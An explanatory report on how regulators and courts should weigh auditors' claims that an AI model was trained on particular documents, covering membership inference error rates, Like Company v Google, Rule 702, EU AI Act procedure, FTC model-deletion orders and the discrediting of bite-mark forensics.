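# Evidentiary standards for model audit findings before regulators act

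## What it means to say that a model was trained on particular data

A training-data claim is an assertion that a company (the developer) trained a particular AI model on a particular document or collection. The New York Times has made such a claim against OpenAI, and Getty Images has made one against the image-generator company Stability AI. A clinic's patients could make one about their letters. Developers have rarely published lists of their training data, so whoever makes the claim must usually argue from the model's behaviour. An outside auditor often makes this argument, and the auditor's conclusion and the evidence for it are together called an audit finding.

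A regulator who receives an audit finding may demand the developer's records, impose a fine or order the company to withdraw the model. Acting on a false finding punishes a developer for something it did not do, but waiting for a perfect one may let a real violation go unpunished. Criminal courts have long heard similar evidence. Experts on bite marks, fingerprints and DNA testify that a trace came from a particular source, and some have been wrong despite their confidence.

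Suppose a newspaper publisher keeps 2,000 articles behind a paywall. It hires an auditor to test a chatbot, and the auditor tells the regulator that the developer trained the model on those articles. This claim could mean at least five different things, and good evidence for one of them may be worthless for another.

### How training works, and why the data stays private

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). It does this using a very large set of numbers, called weights, which start out random. During training, the developer runs text through the model and compares each prediction with the token that actually comes next. The lower the probability the model gave that token, the larger the error, which researchers call the loss. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token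 more probable next time. After billions of these adjustments, the model continues text well in general, and it continues some passages from its training data more accurately than its general ability would explain.

Training leaves only the weights, which contain no index of documents, so nobody can look up an article in them as one would look up a file. The main experimental model in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) had 1.6 billion weights and learned from 33.6 billion tokens, which is small by commercial standards. If the publisher's 2,000 articles run to a thousand tokens each, they would make up about 0.006 per cent of even that dataset.

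Developers could settle most disputes about training data by publishing what they used, but they seldom do. *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data* (Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) describes the origins and legal status of this data as largely undisclosed. Developers have reason to protect their choice of data as a trade secret, and rightholders could use a published list to identify whom to sue.

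### What an outsider can examine

Most auditors start with the model's outputs, the text that any customer can get by typing a question. Outputs are enough for some tests. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025), for example, gives the model the opening of a document, collects several continuations and measures how closely they match the document's actual text.

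Token probabilities are more informative than the output text alone because they also show how strongly the model favoured a word. The developer decides whether an auditor can see them. Rosenblat and colleagues chose OpenAI's models partly because OpenAI's interface then returned probabilities for the twenty most likely tokens at each step, a feature that a company can withdraw at any time.

An auditor who has a model's weights can compute the loss on any text and keep a fixed copy of the model to test again later. Some developers publish their weights, while others would have to agree to share them or receive an order to do so. Even with the weights, the auditor has to infer the training data from the model's outputs.

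The developer's records are a different kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues point out that anyone with the training dataset can easily check whether it contains a document, given an agreed definition of when two texts count as the same. A regulator may be able to compel access to such records where a publisher cannot, but the records are conclusive only if they are complete.

### Members, non-members and mistakes

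Researchers call a document that was in the training data a member, and any other document a non-member. A test that sorts documents into these groups by the model's behaviour is a membership inference test, and it can go wrong in two directions. Suppose that 200 of the publisher's 2,000 articles really were in the training data, and that the auditor's test catches half of the members and wrongly flags one non-member in twenty. (These figures are invented.)

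| Term | Meaning | Number in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Member | A document in the training data | 200 |
| Non-member | A document not in the training data | 1,800 |
| False positive | A non-member that the test reports as a member | 90 |
| False negative | A member that the test misses | 100 |
| Base rate | The share of members among the documents tested | 10% |

The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the test flags, here 90 out of 1,800, or 5 per cent. The true positive rate is the share of members that it flags, here 50 per cent. The regulator most wants to know how many of the flagged articles are members, which neither rate gives. Of the 190 articles the test flags, 90, or nearly half, are non-members.

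If only the base rate changed, so that 1,800 of the articles were members, the same test would flag 900 of them and 10 non-members, and about one flag in a hundred would be wrong. The auditor does not know the base rate in advance. For a paywalled archive, it may well be near 0% or near 100%, because a program collecting web pages either got past the paywall or did not.

### Five claims that are easy to confuse

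The narrowest claim is that the developer used a particular article, meaning that its text was in the data the training procedure processed. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) makes this precise by imagining that the developer collects a dataset containing the article, then tosses a coin to decide whether to delete the article before training. The two possible models differ only in whether they were trained on the article. To support the claim, an auditor must show that the actual model's behaviour would be very unlikely if the article had been deleted. Possible signs of training on the article are that the model assigns its original sentences higher probabilities than equally plausible alternatives, or continues the article word for word.

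Whether a model was trained on a particular article depends on how much of the text has to match. Developers check whether test questions have leaked into their training data by looking for overlapping strings of text, but they use different lengths. According to Liu and colleagues, OpenAI looked for 50 matching characters in its checks on GPT-4, while Meta looked for eight matching tokens in its checks on Llama 3. Eight tokens are about six words, so a minister's remark that every newspaper printed could produce a match. Under an eight-token rule, a developer that had never touched the publisher's site might have to count many of the 2,000 articles as part of its training data. If only a complete match counted, a developer that had trimmed the last paragraph from each article could truthfully deny using any of them.

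A claim that a model was trained on a collection is looser than a claim about a single document, and an auditor can sometimes support it without identifying any particular document that was used. Dataset inference, which pools weak signals from many documents, aims to support this kind of claim. The auditor needs to state what would make the claim true, because "we found signs of your archive" could mean that the developer used all 2,000 articles or only forty of them.

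The closest real parallel to the publisher's case is a study by Rosenblat and colleagues, who tested three OpenAI models on 34 technical books from O'Reilly Media, most of whose text was behind a paywall. They showed each model a real paragraph among three machine-written paraphrases and recorded how often it picked the original. They then compared the results for books published before the model's training data ended with those for books published afterwards. For GPT-4o on the paywalled text, this comparison gave a score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. This means that about 82 times in 100, the model would pick the original more often for a randomly chosen older book than for a randomly chosen newer one.

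The GPT-4o result is suggestive, but it rests on only 24 books, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.96. GPT-4o Mini, whose training data ended at the same date, scored 0.56, perhaps because it learned from different data or because a smaller model retains less. O'Reilly Media lent the books, and one of the three authors is affiliated with the company. The researchers use the term "recognition", which they say is evidence of training but does not establish it alone.

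Nor would it show how the text reached OpenAI. All the books were also in LibGen, an online library of pirated works, and Rosenblat and colleagues acknowledge that the text may have come from there, from a dataset called Books3 or from snippets scattered around the web. The claim that a developer used a copy or quotation of a document is separate from the claim that it used the original. An outsider may be unable to tell which happened, since the model learned from the same words either way. The difference matters a lot if the publisher's complaint is that someone broke through its paywall.

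Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could complete passages that had been deleted from its training data. They trained a model, collected 50-token passages that it could complete verbatim from the first 25 tokens, deleted every exact occurrence of those passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model completed about 40 per cent of them. The researchers searched the data for some of these and found near-duplicates of each. When they deleted any stretch of text that shared five or more consecutive tokens with a passage, the figure fell to about 1 per cent, and much of what remained was predictable material such as counting in Roman numerals. A word-for-word completion is therefore usually strong evidence that the words were in the data in some form, but much weaker evidence that the data included the publisher's own page.

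The claim that the model can state facts about a document is weaker still. Some authors sued OpenAI and offered as evidence that ChatGPT could summarise their books. Zhang and colleagues reply that a model could produce such a summary after training only on the books' Wikipedia pages. They imagine a developer that removes every excerpt of the Harry Potter novels from its data. The model would still assign "Harry Potter" a much higher probability than an invented name, because the web is full of reviews, fan pages and news about him. A newspaper scoop has the same problem on a smaller scale. Other outlets report the story within hours, and a model trained on their reports can correctly give its substance in different words, even if the developer never held the original.

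The remaining claim is that the product fetched the article when the user asked a question. This does not involve training, and the model's weights may hold no trace of the article. Many chatbots can search the web, fetch a page and write an answer with that page as context, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation, grounding or retrieval. Such answers often carry links and cover recent events, and they may change when the publisher edits the page. An auditor who can switch web search off should do so before testing anything else. Otherwise, asking about an article published well after training ended is a useful check for retrieval, although the cut-off dates that developers announce are not always exact.

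### Like Company v Google

A Hungarian case shows how easily claims about a model's training data can be confused with claims about its answers. Like Company runs several websites, including balatonkornyeke.hu, which publishes free, advertising-funded articles about Lake Balaton. It sued Google in a Budapest court, alleging that Google had used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot and had reproduced them in the chatbot's answers between June 2023 and May 2024. The Budapest court referred four questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union, two about training and two about the answers. It was the first generative AI case to reach that court.

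The evidence was thin and rather odd. In July 2023 the site reported that a singer named Kozsó wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at the lake. As Rijo (2026), in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, recounts, an unknown user later asked Gemini to summarise the article that had appeared on balatonkornyeke.hu about Kozsó's plan. Gemini's summary described a pool 25 metres long, 15 wide and 5 deep, holding 1,000 cubic metres of water, and mentioned critics of the scheme. The article contained none of this. (A pool of those dimensions would hold 1,875 cubic metres.)

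That exchange is weak evidence that the model was trained on the article. The prompt supplied the website, the singer and the dolphins, and the model invented the details it added, so it could have written the summary without having learned from the article.

In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (3 November 2026), Maciej Szpunar, who advised the Court on the case, similarly found that nothing supported the assumption that Google had trained Gemini's models on Like Company's articles. He advised the Court to reject both training questions as hypothetical, partly for that reason and partly because, in his view, training is not an "online use" of a press publication, which is what the publisher's right covers. He did not rule out that Google had used the articles.

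Szpunar did accept that the chatbot had "presumably" used the articles to respond to users, and he analysed that use as retrieval. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the opinion, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considered that a chatbot may in some circumstances infringe a publisher's right if it fetches an article and recognisably reuses its form of expression, but not if it only repeats the facts. Like Company therefore had an arguable legal theory about retrieval despite its weak case on training, though Rijo reports that Szpunar doubted whether the dolphin summary itself would meet the test.

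The participants had trouble agreeing on what the product did. Google's position, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's note *CJEU to rule on AI and copyright in a landmark case*, is that Gemini generates answers without storing or retrieving copies, and that any resemblance to the articles is incidental or a hallucination. At the hearing, Google's lawyer conceded that such systems cannot completely rule out reproducing memorised text, but said there was no evidence of it in this case, Hong reports for Courthouse News. Advocate General Szpunar called the Budapest court "evidently lost in the AI landscape", and the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais notes in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026) that the court had described the technology imprecisely.

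The opinion does not bind the Court's judges, who began deliberating after Szpunar delivered it and had not ruled by early December 2026. Two more Hungarian references on generative AI and copyright, *Manchester United Fanatics Klub* and *Mobilguru*, are pending.

The newspaper publisher's auditor could face the same problem as Like Company. If the file contains only answers to prompts that named the newspaper and the story, with web search on, it is evidence about retrieval at most. If it contains long passages that the model reproduced with web search off, the words were probably in the training data, but the regulator still has to ask whether they came from the publisher's site or from someone who had copied them.

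## Admissibility, burden and standard of proof

An auditor who has decided which claim to make still has to convince a decision-maker. Whether a regulator can act on the report about the publisher's archive depends on four separate legal ideas.

Admissibility determines whether the decision-maker may consider the report. The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence falls short, usually the party making the accusation. The standard of proof is how probable a fact must be before the decision-maker may treat it as established. The standard of review applies only after the regulator has acted, and determines how closely a court checks the decision.

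Getty Images dropped its training claim against Stability AI during their 2025 trial in London because it could not meet its burden of proof. Stability accepted that its model had learned from at least some of Getty's pictures, but Getty also had to prove that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and it had no evidence of that.

The standard of proof can matter just as much. In the invented test of the publisher's 2,000 articles, about 53 per cent of the 190 flagged articles were members. For any single flagged article, that barely meets a "more likely than not" standard and falls far short if the decision-maker must be firmly convinced. The publisher would have a much stronger claim about the collection as a whole. If the developer had used none of the articles, a test with a 5 per cent false positive rate would flag about 100 of them. Chance is unlikely to explain 190, provided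 that the 5 per cent rate holds for these articles and the test's errors are independent.

### Rule 702 and the Daubert factors

In US federal courts, a judge decides whether an expert may testify. The Supreme Court gave trial judges this gatekeeping task in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), and Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now governs it. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) includes the rule's text and notes from the advisory committee that drafts the evidence rules, which list five factors from *Daubert* that a judge may weigh.

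The first factor is whether the expert's technique can be, or has been, tested. An auditor could meet it by running the test on models whose training data is public. The second is peer review and publication, which many membership inference tests have had, though an auditor's in-house variant may not. The judge may also consider the technique's known or potential error rate, which here means chiefly the false positive rate on documents like the publisher's articles. The fourth factor is whether standards control how the expert works, such as a written procedure that fixes the prompts and the cut-off score before the auditor sees any results. The last is general acceptance among scientists, which the developer's lawyer could dispute by first citing Zhang and colleagues' paper, *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data*.

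No single factor is decisive, and the committee's notes add others that courts have used, such as whether the expert has accounted for obvious alternative explanations. This may be the hardest factor to satisfy for a training-data claim, since the model may have learned the same words from a copy, a quotation or a near-duplicate.

Koehler (2018), in *How Trial Judges Should Think About Forensic Science Evidence*, calls the guidance sensible but vague, because a judge has no obvious way to know whether an error rate is comfortably low. Koehler adds that trial courts routinely admitted bite-mark evidence despite the lack of science behind it, often because other courts had done so.

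The committee tightened the rule in December 2023. The party offering an expert must now show that it is "more likely than not" that the testimony will help the court, rests on sufficient facts, uses reliable methods and applies them reliably to the case. Many courts had left the factual basis and the application for the jury to weigh, which the committee calls an error. An expert's opinion must also stay within what the method can support. The committee had forensic experts especially in mind. It wants them to avoid claiming absolute certainty when their method is subjective, and wants the judge to receive an estimate of the error rate where possible.

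The committee's reporter recalls in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* that Eric Lander, who was co-chairing a review of forensic testimony for the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, asked for a committee note setting out reliability requirements. When told that a note could only accompany an amendment, Lander asked whether the committee could "change a comma".

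It is easier to get an expert's testimony admitted than to win the case. The publisher would have to show that the auditor's method is probably reliable and, separately, that the claim about the training data is probably true. The notes in the U.S. Code quote an appeals court as saying that the reliability requirement "is lower than the merits standard of correctness". A judge could well admit a test with a carefully measured 5 per cent false positive rate and then find that the test does not prove the use of any particular article.

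### Proposed Rule 707

The committee has also spent three years on evidence produced by AI. Its proposed Rule 707 would apply when a party offers an AI system's output without an expert to vouch for it. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, the committee's chair, Furman (2026), gives the example of face-recognition evidence from a witness who only "pressed the button". Under the revised draft, the party would have to meet the same reliability requirements as under Rule 702 and would ordinarily need an expert to do so. In exceptional circumstances, other proof could suffice, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies showing a low rate of error. Under the draft note, judges would also consider whether anyone has validated the system in circumstances similar to the case and whether the other side can get access to it.

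Most audit findings come with an auditor who can testify, so Rule 702 would already cover them. Rule 707 would matter if the publisher bought a commercial detection tool and submitted only its score. It might also cover a chatbot's own answer about whether it was trained on the archive, though offering that as proof would be unwise.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 may never take effect. According to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, public comment on the first draft ran from August 2025 to February 2026. In May 2026 the advisory committee revised the draft but decided against a second round of comment for now, and in June the Standing Committee above it sent the rule back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible effective date more than three years away. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested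 Topics and Questions for Consideration* notes that the advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

### What a US agency has to show

All of this concerns courts, but an agency that hears a case itself usually works under looser rules. *Evidentiary Rules for Administrative Hearings* (2026) opens with an imagined nurse in Florida who may lose a licence over a co-worker's email describing the nurse as smelling of alcohol at work. The co-worker is unavailable to testify, but the judge considers the email because the formal rules of evidence do not apply.

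US federal agencies can also admit evidence freely. Under *5 U.S.C. § 556*, an agency holding a formal hearing may receive any oral or documentary evidence, although it should exclude what is irrelevant or repetitive. The side that wants an order bears the burden of proof, and the order must rest on reliable, probative and substantial evidence. An agency can therefore admit an audit finding that is too weak to support an order. The National Association of Administrative Law Judiciary advises judges to distinguish between admitting questionable evidence and relying on it. Some agencies have stricter admission rules, such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, which excludes unreliable evidence from its hearings.

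Whether agencies should apply *Daubert* anyway depends partly on what one thinks agencies are for, according to a 2017 discussion from the Oklahoma Bar Association. If their overriding purpose is to protect the public from perceived harms, that weighs against strict tests for expert evidence. But an agency that is free to act on unreliable evidence may impose expensive restrictions for no good reason. *Evidentiary Rules for Administrative Hearings* questions *Daubert*'s usefulness in this setting and proposes simpler alternatives, including appointed experts and deference to the expert community. Deference would do little to help a hearing judge assess membership inference, since the experts disagree about what the tests can prove.

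An agency needs very little evidence to start asking questions. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may demand records on mere suspicion of a violation, or even to assure itself that there is none, if it has the authority and the demand is reasonably specific and relevant. The auditor's report would easily justify such a demand. To issue a formal complaint, the FTC needs "reason to believe" that the company has broken the law. An order after a contested hearing generally requires a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, as the Court confirmed in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981).

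If the developer appeals, the court checks whether the agency had substantial evidence rather than deciding the facts afresh. Substantial evidence means enough for a reasonable person to accept the agency's conclusion, which can be surprisingly little. In *Biestek v. Berryhill* (2019), an expert testified at a disability-benefits hearing about how many jobs a former construction worker could still do. She relied partly on private surveys that she refused to hand over because they came from confidential client files. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that her refusal did not automatically disqualify the testimony as substantial evidence, though a judge could count it against her. On the same reasoning, an auditor's refusal to share prompts or code would not by itself invalidate an agency's decision.

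Stricter evidence rules often apply again when an agency seeks a fine. The FTC must generally go to federal court to obtain a civil penalty, and Rule 702 applies there. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that defendants facing civil penalties for securities fraud have a right to a jury trial, which an agency's own hearing cannot provide.

### Penalty cases in the EU and the UK

EU courts have no close equivalent of Rule 702. They apply the principle of free evaluation of evidence, under which almost any evidence is admissible and the judges decide how credible it is. The standard of proof is demanding. Most of the case law on it comes from competition cases, where the European Commission must prove an infringement with evidence precise and consistent enough to support a firm conviction that it took place. The company gets the benefit of any remaining doubt. Individual items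 may be weak as long as the evidence as a whole meets the standard.

One competition case closely resembles a training-data claim. In 1984 the Commission decided that dozens of wood-pulp producers had coordinated their prices. It inferred this partly from the fact that they had announced similar prices at nearly the same time. The Court of Justice commissioned its own expert reports and in 1993 annulled most of the decision. It held that parallel behaviour proves coordination only if coordination is the only plausible explanation.

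An auditor who infers training from a model's outputs makes the same kind of argument. If EU judges applied the wood-pulp reasoning to a case that rested on outputs alone, the developer might win by plausibly explaining how the model learned the words elsewhere. Liu and colleagues' experiment, in which a model completed many passages after every exact copy was removed from its training data, would support that explanation. The courts have been less receptive to alternative explanations where the Commission also holds incriminating documents, so the Commission has good reason to obtain the developer's records first.

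Judicial review in the EU is also closer than under the American test. Since *Commission v Tetra Laval* (2005), EU judges have checked whether the Commission's evidence is accurate, reliable, consistent and complete, and whether it can support the conclusions drawn from it. The Court of Justice has unlimited jurisdiction over fines under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, so it can cancel, reduce or increase them.

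The UK's civil standard, the balance of probabilities, also means more likely than not. In *Re B* (2008), a child-protection case, the House of Lords held that serious allegations do not require a higher standard, although a judge may still need better evidence to believe something inherently improbable. A tribunal can re-examine the facts behind a regulator's fine. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, fined the London pharmacy Doorstep Dispensaree £275,000 for leaving patient records in unlocked containers, based on an estimate that there were 500,000 documents. A later count found about 67,000, and in 2021 the tribunal cut the fine to £92,000. If an auditor cannot tell whether a developer used 40 articles or 2,000, a regulator's fine based on the audit could be reduced in the same way.

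### From model access to a fine under Regulation 2026/1755

The AI Act gives the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, power over providers of general-purpose models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini reports that these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, although providers of models released before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, that would exceed €9 billion (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

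The Act requires a provider to publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Using the publisher's articles is not in itself an offence under the Act, but an audit finding could be evidence that the summary is misleading or that the provider ignored its policy. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedure for pursuing such a case.

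| Step | Main conditions | Level of proof stated |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the model | Access must suit the purpose of the evaluation | None |
| Interim measures | Urgency, because of a risk of serious damage | "Prima facie finding" of an infringement |
| Opening of proceedings | The conduct must be of a kind the Act allows the Commission to fine | None |
| Preliminary findings | The Commission must notify the provider of them before any fine | None |
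| Reply and access to the file | At least 21 days to reply | None |
| Fine | Intentional or negligent breach, generally within five years | None |

The Commission can begin by requesting documents. If these are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Its decision must specify the technical means, conditions and time limit for access. Access can include the weights, the source code and everything the provider's employees can reach, which is far more than the publisher's auditor had. The Commission does not have to show that an infringement is likely before it asks. Wilson Sonsini notes that, in practice, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues".

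Interim measures are the only step with an express standard of proof, and that standard is low. The European Commission may order a provider to keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding, before it opens proceedings. The Regulation does not define the phrase, but it means roughly that the infringement appears likely at first sight. In *La Cinq v Commission* (1992), a competition case, the EU's lower court held that a prima facie finding does not require the certainty needed for a final decision. The Commission could therefore have a model taken off the market on weaker evidence than it would need to impose a modest fine.

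This power applies only in urgent cases, where there is a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. A chatbot that recites a clinic's letters might qualify, but the publisher would probably struggle to show that lost subscriptions do. Outside emergencies, the Act allows the Commission to have a model withdrawn where this is "necessary and appropriate", again without a stated level of proof. Before the Commission demands measures to reduce a systemic risk, however, an evaluation must have raised "serious and substantiated concern" of that risk.

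Once proceedings are open, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings before it can impose a fine. The provider then has at least 21 days to reply in no more than 50 pages, not counting annexes of evidence. It can ask for more time, but the Commission may ignore anything that arrives late. Three weeks is short for answering a statistical argument. In that time, the provider of a large model could hardly train a reference model without the disputed articles and show that it behaved in the same way.

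The provider can see the Commission's file only after receiving the preliminary findings. It then gets the documents those findings mention, with confidential parts removed. The complete file generally goes only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who are not allowed to show it to the provider's staff. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them. These limits protect material such as a publisher's unpublished archive or a clinic's letters, but the engineers who know how the developer assembled its data may never see the auditor's raw results. The outside experts would then have to spot any mistakes without the engineers' help.

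Neither the Regulation nor the AI Act's provisions on fines state how strong the evidence must be at the final step, so the courts would have to set the standard. They would probably borrow the firm-conviction test from competition law, because the Commission also imposes fines under the AI Act. No EU court has yet ruled on a fine under the Act.

### Orders to delete models

US regulators have already made companies destroy models because of how the companies obtained the training data. In 2021 the FTC alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, had misled users about when it applied face recognition to their photos. The complaint also alleged that between September 2017 and August 2019 the company combined millions of faces from those photos with public datasets to develop its own face-recognition technology. A settlement required Everalbum to delete the resulting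 models and algorithms. The complaint describes four training datasets that Everalbum compiled, in detail that almost certainly came from the company, so the FTC did not have to infer any of this from the models' behaviour.

The case against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, rested on sign-up pages and account records. WW offered a weight-loss app called Kurbo to children as young as eight, and the government alleged in 2022 that the company had collected their data without proper parental consent. Hundreds of users had registered as teenagers or adults and later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13, but kept their accounts. WW paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy any models built with the children's data. Because the order covered any such model, the government did not need to prove which data a particular model was trained on.

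The FTC's 2019 order against the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica also covered algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. The company had gone bankrupt and did not contest the complaint. Everalbum and WW settled without admitting the allegations. The FTC therefore did not have to defend its account of the data in a contested proceeding in any of these cases, as it would if a developer denied using the publisher's articles.

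Evidence about a system's behaviour played a large part in the FTC's 2023 case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, which ended in a settlement that required models to be deleted. Rite Aid had used face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters. The FTC alleged that in one five-day period the system produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores across the country, all supposedly matching one person's picture. Those alerts were good evidence that the system was inaccurate, but the FTC did not use them to work out what data the system was trained on.

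## Whether a detection method can work at all: the lesson of bite marks

If the developer denies using the publisher's articles, its lawyers can challenge the auditor's report in two ways. They can argue that the auditor made a mistake, such as leaving web search on, or that the test is unreliable even when performed correctly. The auditor can correct a mistake by running the test again, but that will not help if the test itself is unreliable.

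### Foundational validity and validity as applied

Forensic science has names for both lines of attack, taken from the review that Eric Lander was co-chairing when he asked for the committee note on Rule 702. That review, *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) by the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), defines a method as having foundational validity if empirical studies have measured how repeatable, reproducible and accurate it is and found it good enough for its intended use. A method is repeatable if an examiner who sees the same samples twice gives the same answer, and reproducible if other examiners give it too. Showing accuracy requires measuring how often the method is wrong. An error rate that is tolerable when police are deciding whom to question may be far too high for a conviction.

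Validity as applied concerns the case at hand. The examiner must be able to use the method reliably, must have done so, and must not claim more than the studies support. If the studies found one false match in 50, the examiner may not imply a lower rate. The samples in those studies must also be relevant to the case.

PCAST meant these concepts to match Rule 702's requirements of reliable methods and reliable application. For methods that depend on an examiner's judgement, PCAST accepts only black-box studies as proof of foundational validity. In these studies, organisers who know the true answers give samples to many examiners and count the errors. Experience, certificates, codes of ethics and agreement among practitioners are no substitute. PCAST regards a statement that two samples look alike as "scientifically meaningless" if the error rate is unknown.

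### How bite-mark comparison failed

A forensic dentist who compares bite marks first decides whether an injury came from human teeth. If so, the dentist takes a mould of a suspect's teeth, compares it with the injury and judges whether the suspect could have made the mark. There is no agreed rule for how similar the two must be. The practice assumes that the arrangement of the front teeth differs substantially from person to person and that skin records those differences accurately.

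The best-known evidence that teeth are unique was a 1984 paper by the dentist Raymond Rawson and colleagues. They took 12 measurements from each of 397 bites in wax and calculated that the chance of two bites agreeing on all 12 was less than one in six trillion. This calculation assumed that the measurements were independent, but they had no evidence for that, and a crooked tooth tends to push its neighbours. The researchers also never checked whether any of the 397 bites matched each other.

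In 2010 Mary Bush, a dental researcher in Buffalo, and her colleagues made that kind of comparison with laser scans of 344 sets of teeth. PCAST reports that they found 32 matches across five teeth. On the 1984 assumptions, the chance of finding even one was less than one in a million.

Skin records bite marks poorly. Researchers who made bite marks on pigs and human cadavers found distortion in every direction, and one study found that marks from the same teeth had inconsistent measurements. The distortion is probably worse in real bites, which often happen during a struggle that stretches and twists the skin.

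Examiners also disagreed about what they were looking at. The American Board of Forensic Odontology, which certifies forensic dentists in the United States, showed photographs of 100 injuries to 38 of its certified examiners. It asked whether there was enough evidence to give an opinion, whether the injury was a human bite mark, and whether distinct tooth marks were visible. All 38 agreed on the first question for only four of the 100 injuries, and at least 90 per cent agreed on all three questions for only eight.

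In an Australian study of 15 forensic dentists, the most experienced tended to have the widest range of opinions. One was certain that teeth had made the marks in a photograph because, in an earlier case, scratching dental models down an arm had left marks that looked just like them.

Few studies had measured how often examiners named the wrong biter, and those that did found high error rates. In a 1975 experiment with bites in pig skin, two examiners wrongly attributed 28 per cent of photographs taken immediately and 84 per cent of those taken a day later. Two studies from 2001 found false positive rates of about 11 and 16 per cent, even though the task was easier than real casework. The true biter was always or nearly always among the options, so an examiner could do well by choosing the closest match. A 2010 study included bites from a person whose teeth the examiners never received. Certified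 dentists matched those bites to somebody else 17 per cent of the time.

PCAST concluded that bite-mark analysis was far from meeting the standard for foundational validity, and advised against spending significant resources on trying to rescue it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, then reviewed more than 400 sources. The draft of that review, *Bitemark Analysis* (Sauerwein, Butler and colleagues, 2022), found that the data did not support either premise, or a third premise that examiners can reliably interpret the marks.

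The final version reached the same conclusions in March 2023. According to *Is "Bitemark Analysis" Better than "Bitemark Comparisons"?* (2023), a NIST-supported standards organisation soon announced that its forensic dentistry subcommittee does not develop standards for identifying people from bite marks. Some forensic dentists objected. AAFS's *Forensic Odontology Response to the NIST Report and CIFS Video* argues that NIST's reviewers lacked expertise in the field and should have asked a range of dentists to comment on their main conclusions. Consulting more dentists might have improved the terminology, but it would not have supplied the missing error rates.

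### Why courts kept admitting it

Courts admitted bite-mark evidence despite some warning against it. Sauerwein and colleagues cite a British dentist who asked people to bite into food in 1960 and concluded that courts should never admit tooth marks in flesh as evidence of identity. In *People v. Marx* (1975), a California appeals court upheld a conviction that relied on a bite mark, while acknowledging that there was no established science of identifying people from bite marks. Later courts cited the decision as a reason to admit more of them. In 2013, a New York judge allowed bite-mark evidence at a murder trial even though Bush had testified against admitting it, according to The Intercept (2016).

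PCAST notes that many courts still admit forensic methods because of precedents set before the methods' problems were discovered. It argues that, from a scientific standpoint, courts should reconsider when new facts falsify old assumptions. Regulators could rely on precedent in the same way with AI audits. If one regulator accepts a membership inference test because nobody challenges it, others may treat that decision as evidence that the test works.

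Robert Lee Stinson's case shows why following professional standards is not enough when the method itself has no foundational validity. According to the Innocence Project's *Description of bite mark exonerations and statistical analysis* (2021), two dentists told a Wisconsin jury that only Stinson could have bitten the victim. One of them, Rawson, chaired the American Board of Forensic Odontology's bite-mark standards committee. He called the evidence "overwhelming" and testified that his colleague's methods complied with the board's standards. DNA from the victim's sweater later excluded Stinson, who left prison in 2009.

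At a 1995 trial, another board-certified dentist testified that a bite mark "was made by Gerard Richardson". The Innocence Project's *Description of Bite Mark Exonerations* (2023) reports that Richardson spent nearly 20 years in prison before DNA proved his innocence. By 2025 the organisation had counted 32 people in the United States who were convicted largely on bite mark evidence and later exonerated.

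Two more convictions were thrown out in June 2026. In one case, the Louisiana Supreme Court unanimously upheld a decision to overturn the 1998 murder conviction of Jimmie Duncan, whom a jury had sentenced to death over the drowning of his girlfriend's toddler. Chief Justice John Weimer compared the bite-mark evidence to the water tests that witch-hunters used in the 17th century. According to ProPublica, a video that the jurors never saw shows the dentist Michael West grinding a mould of Duncan's teeth into the child's body, seemingly creating marks where there had been none. West said under oath in 2011 that he no longer thought the method reliable enough for court.

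According to KATC, the prosecutor had argued that a change in science does not count as new evidence. The court disagreed, and in passages that the Death Penalty Information Center quotes, it held that the later evidence "substantially undermined" the forensic basis of the case rather than merely offering a competing interpretation. The prosecutor has said he would retry Duncan.

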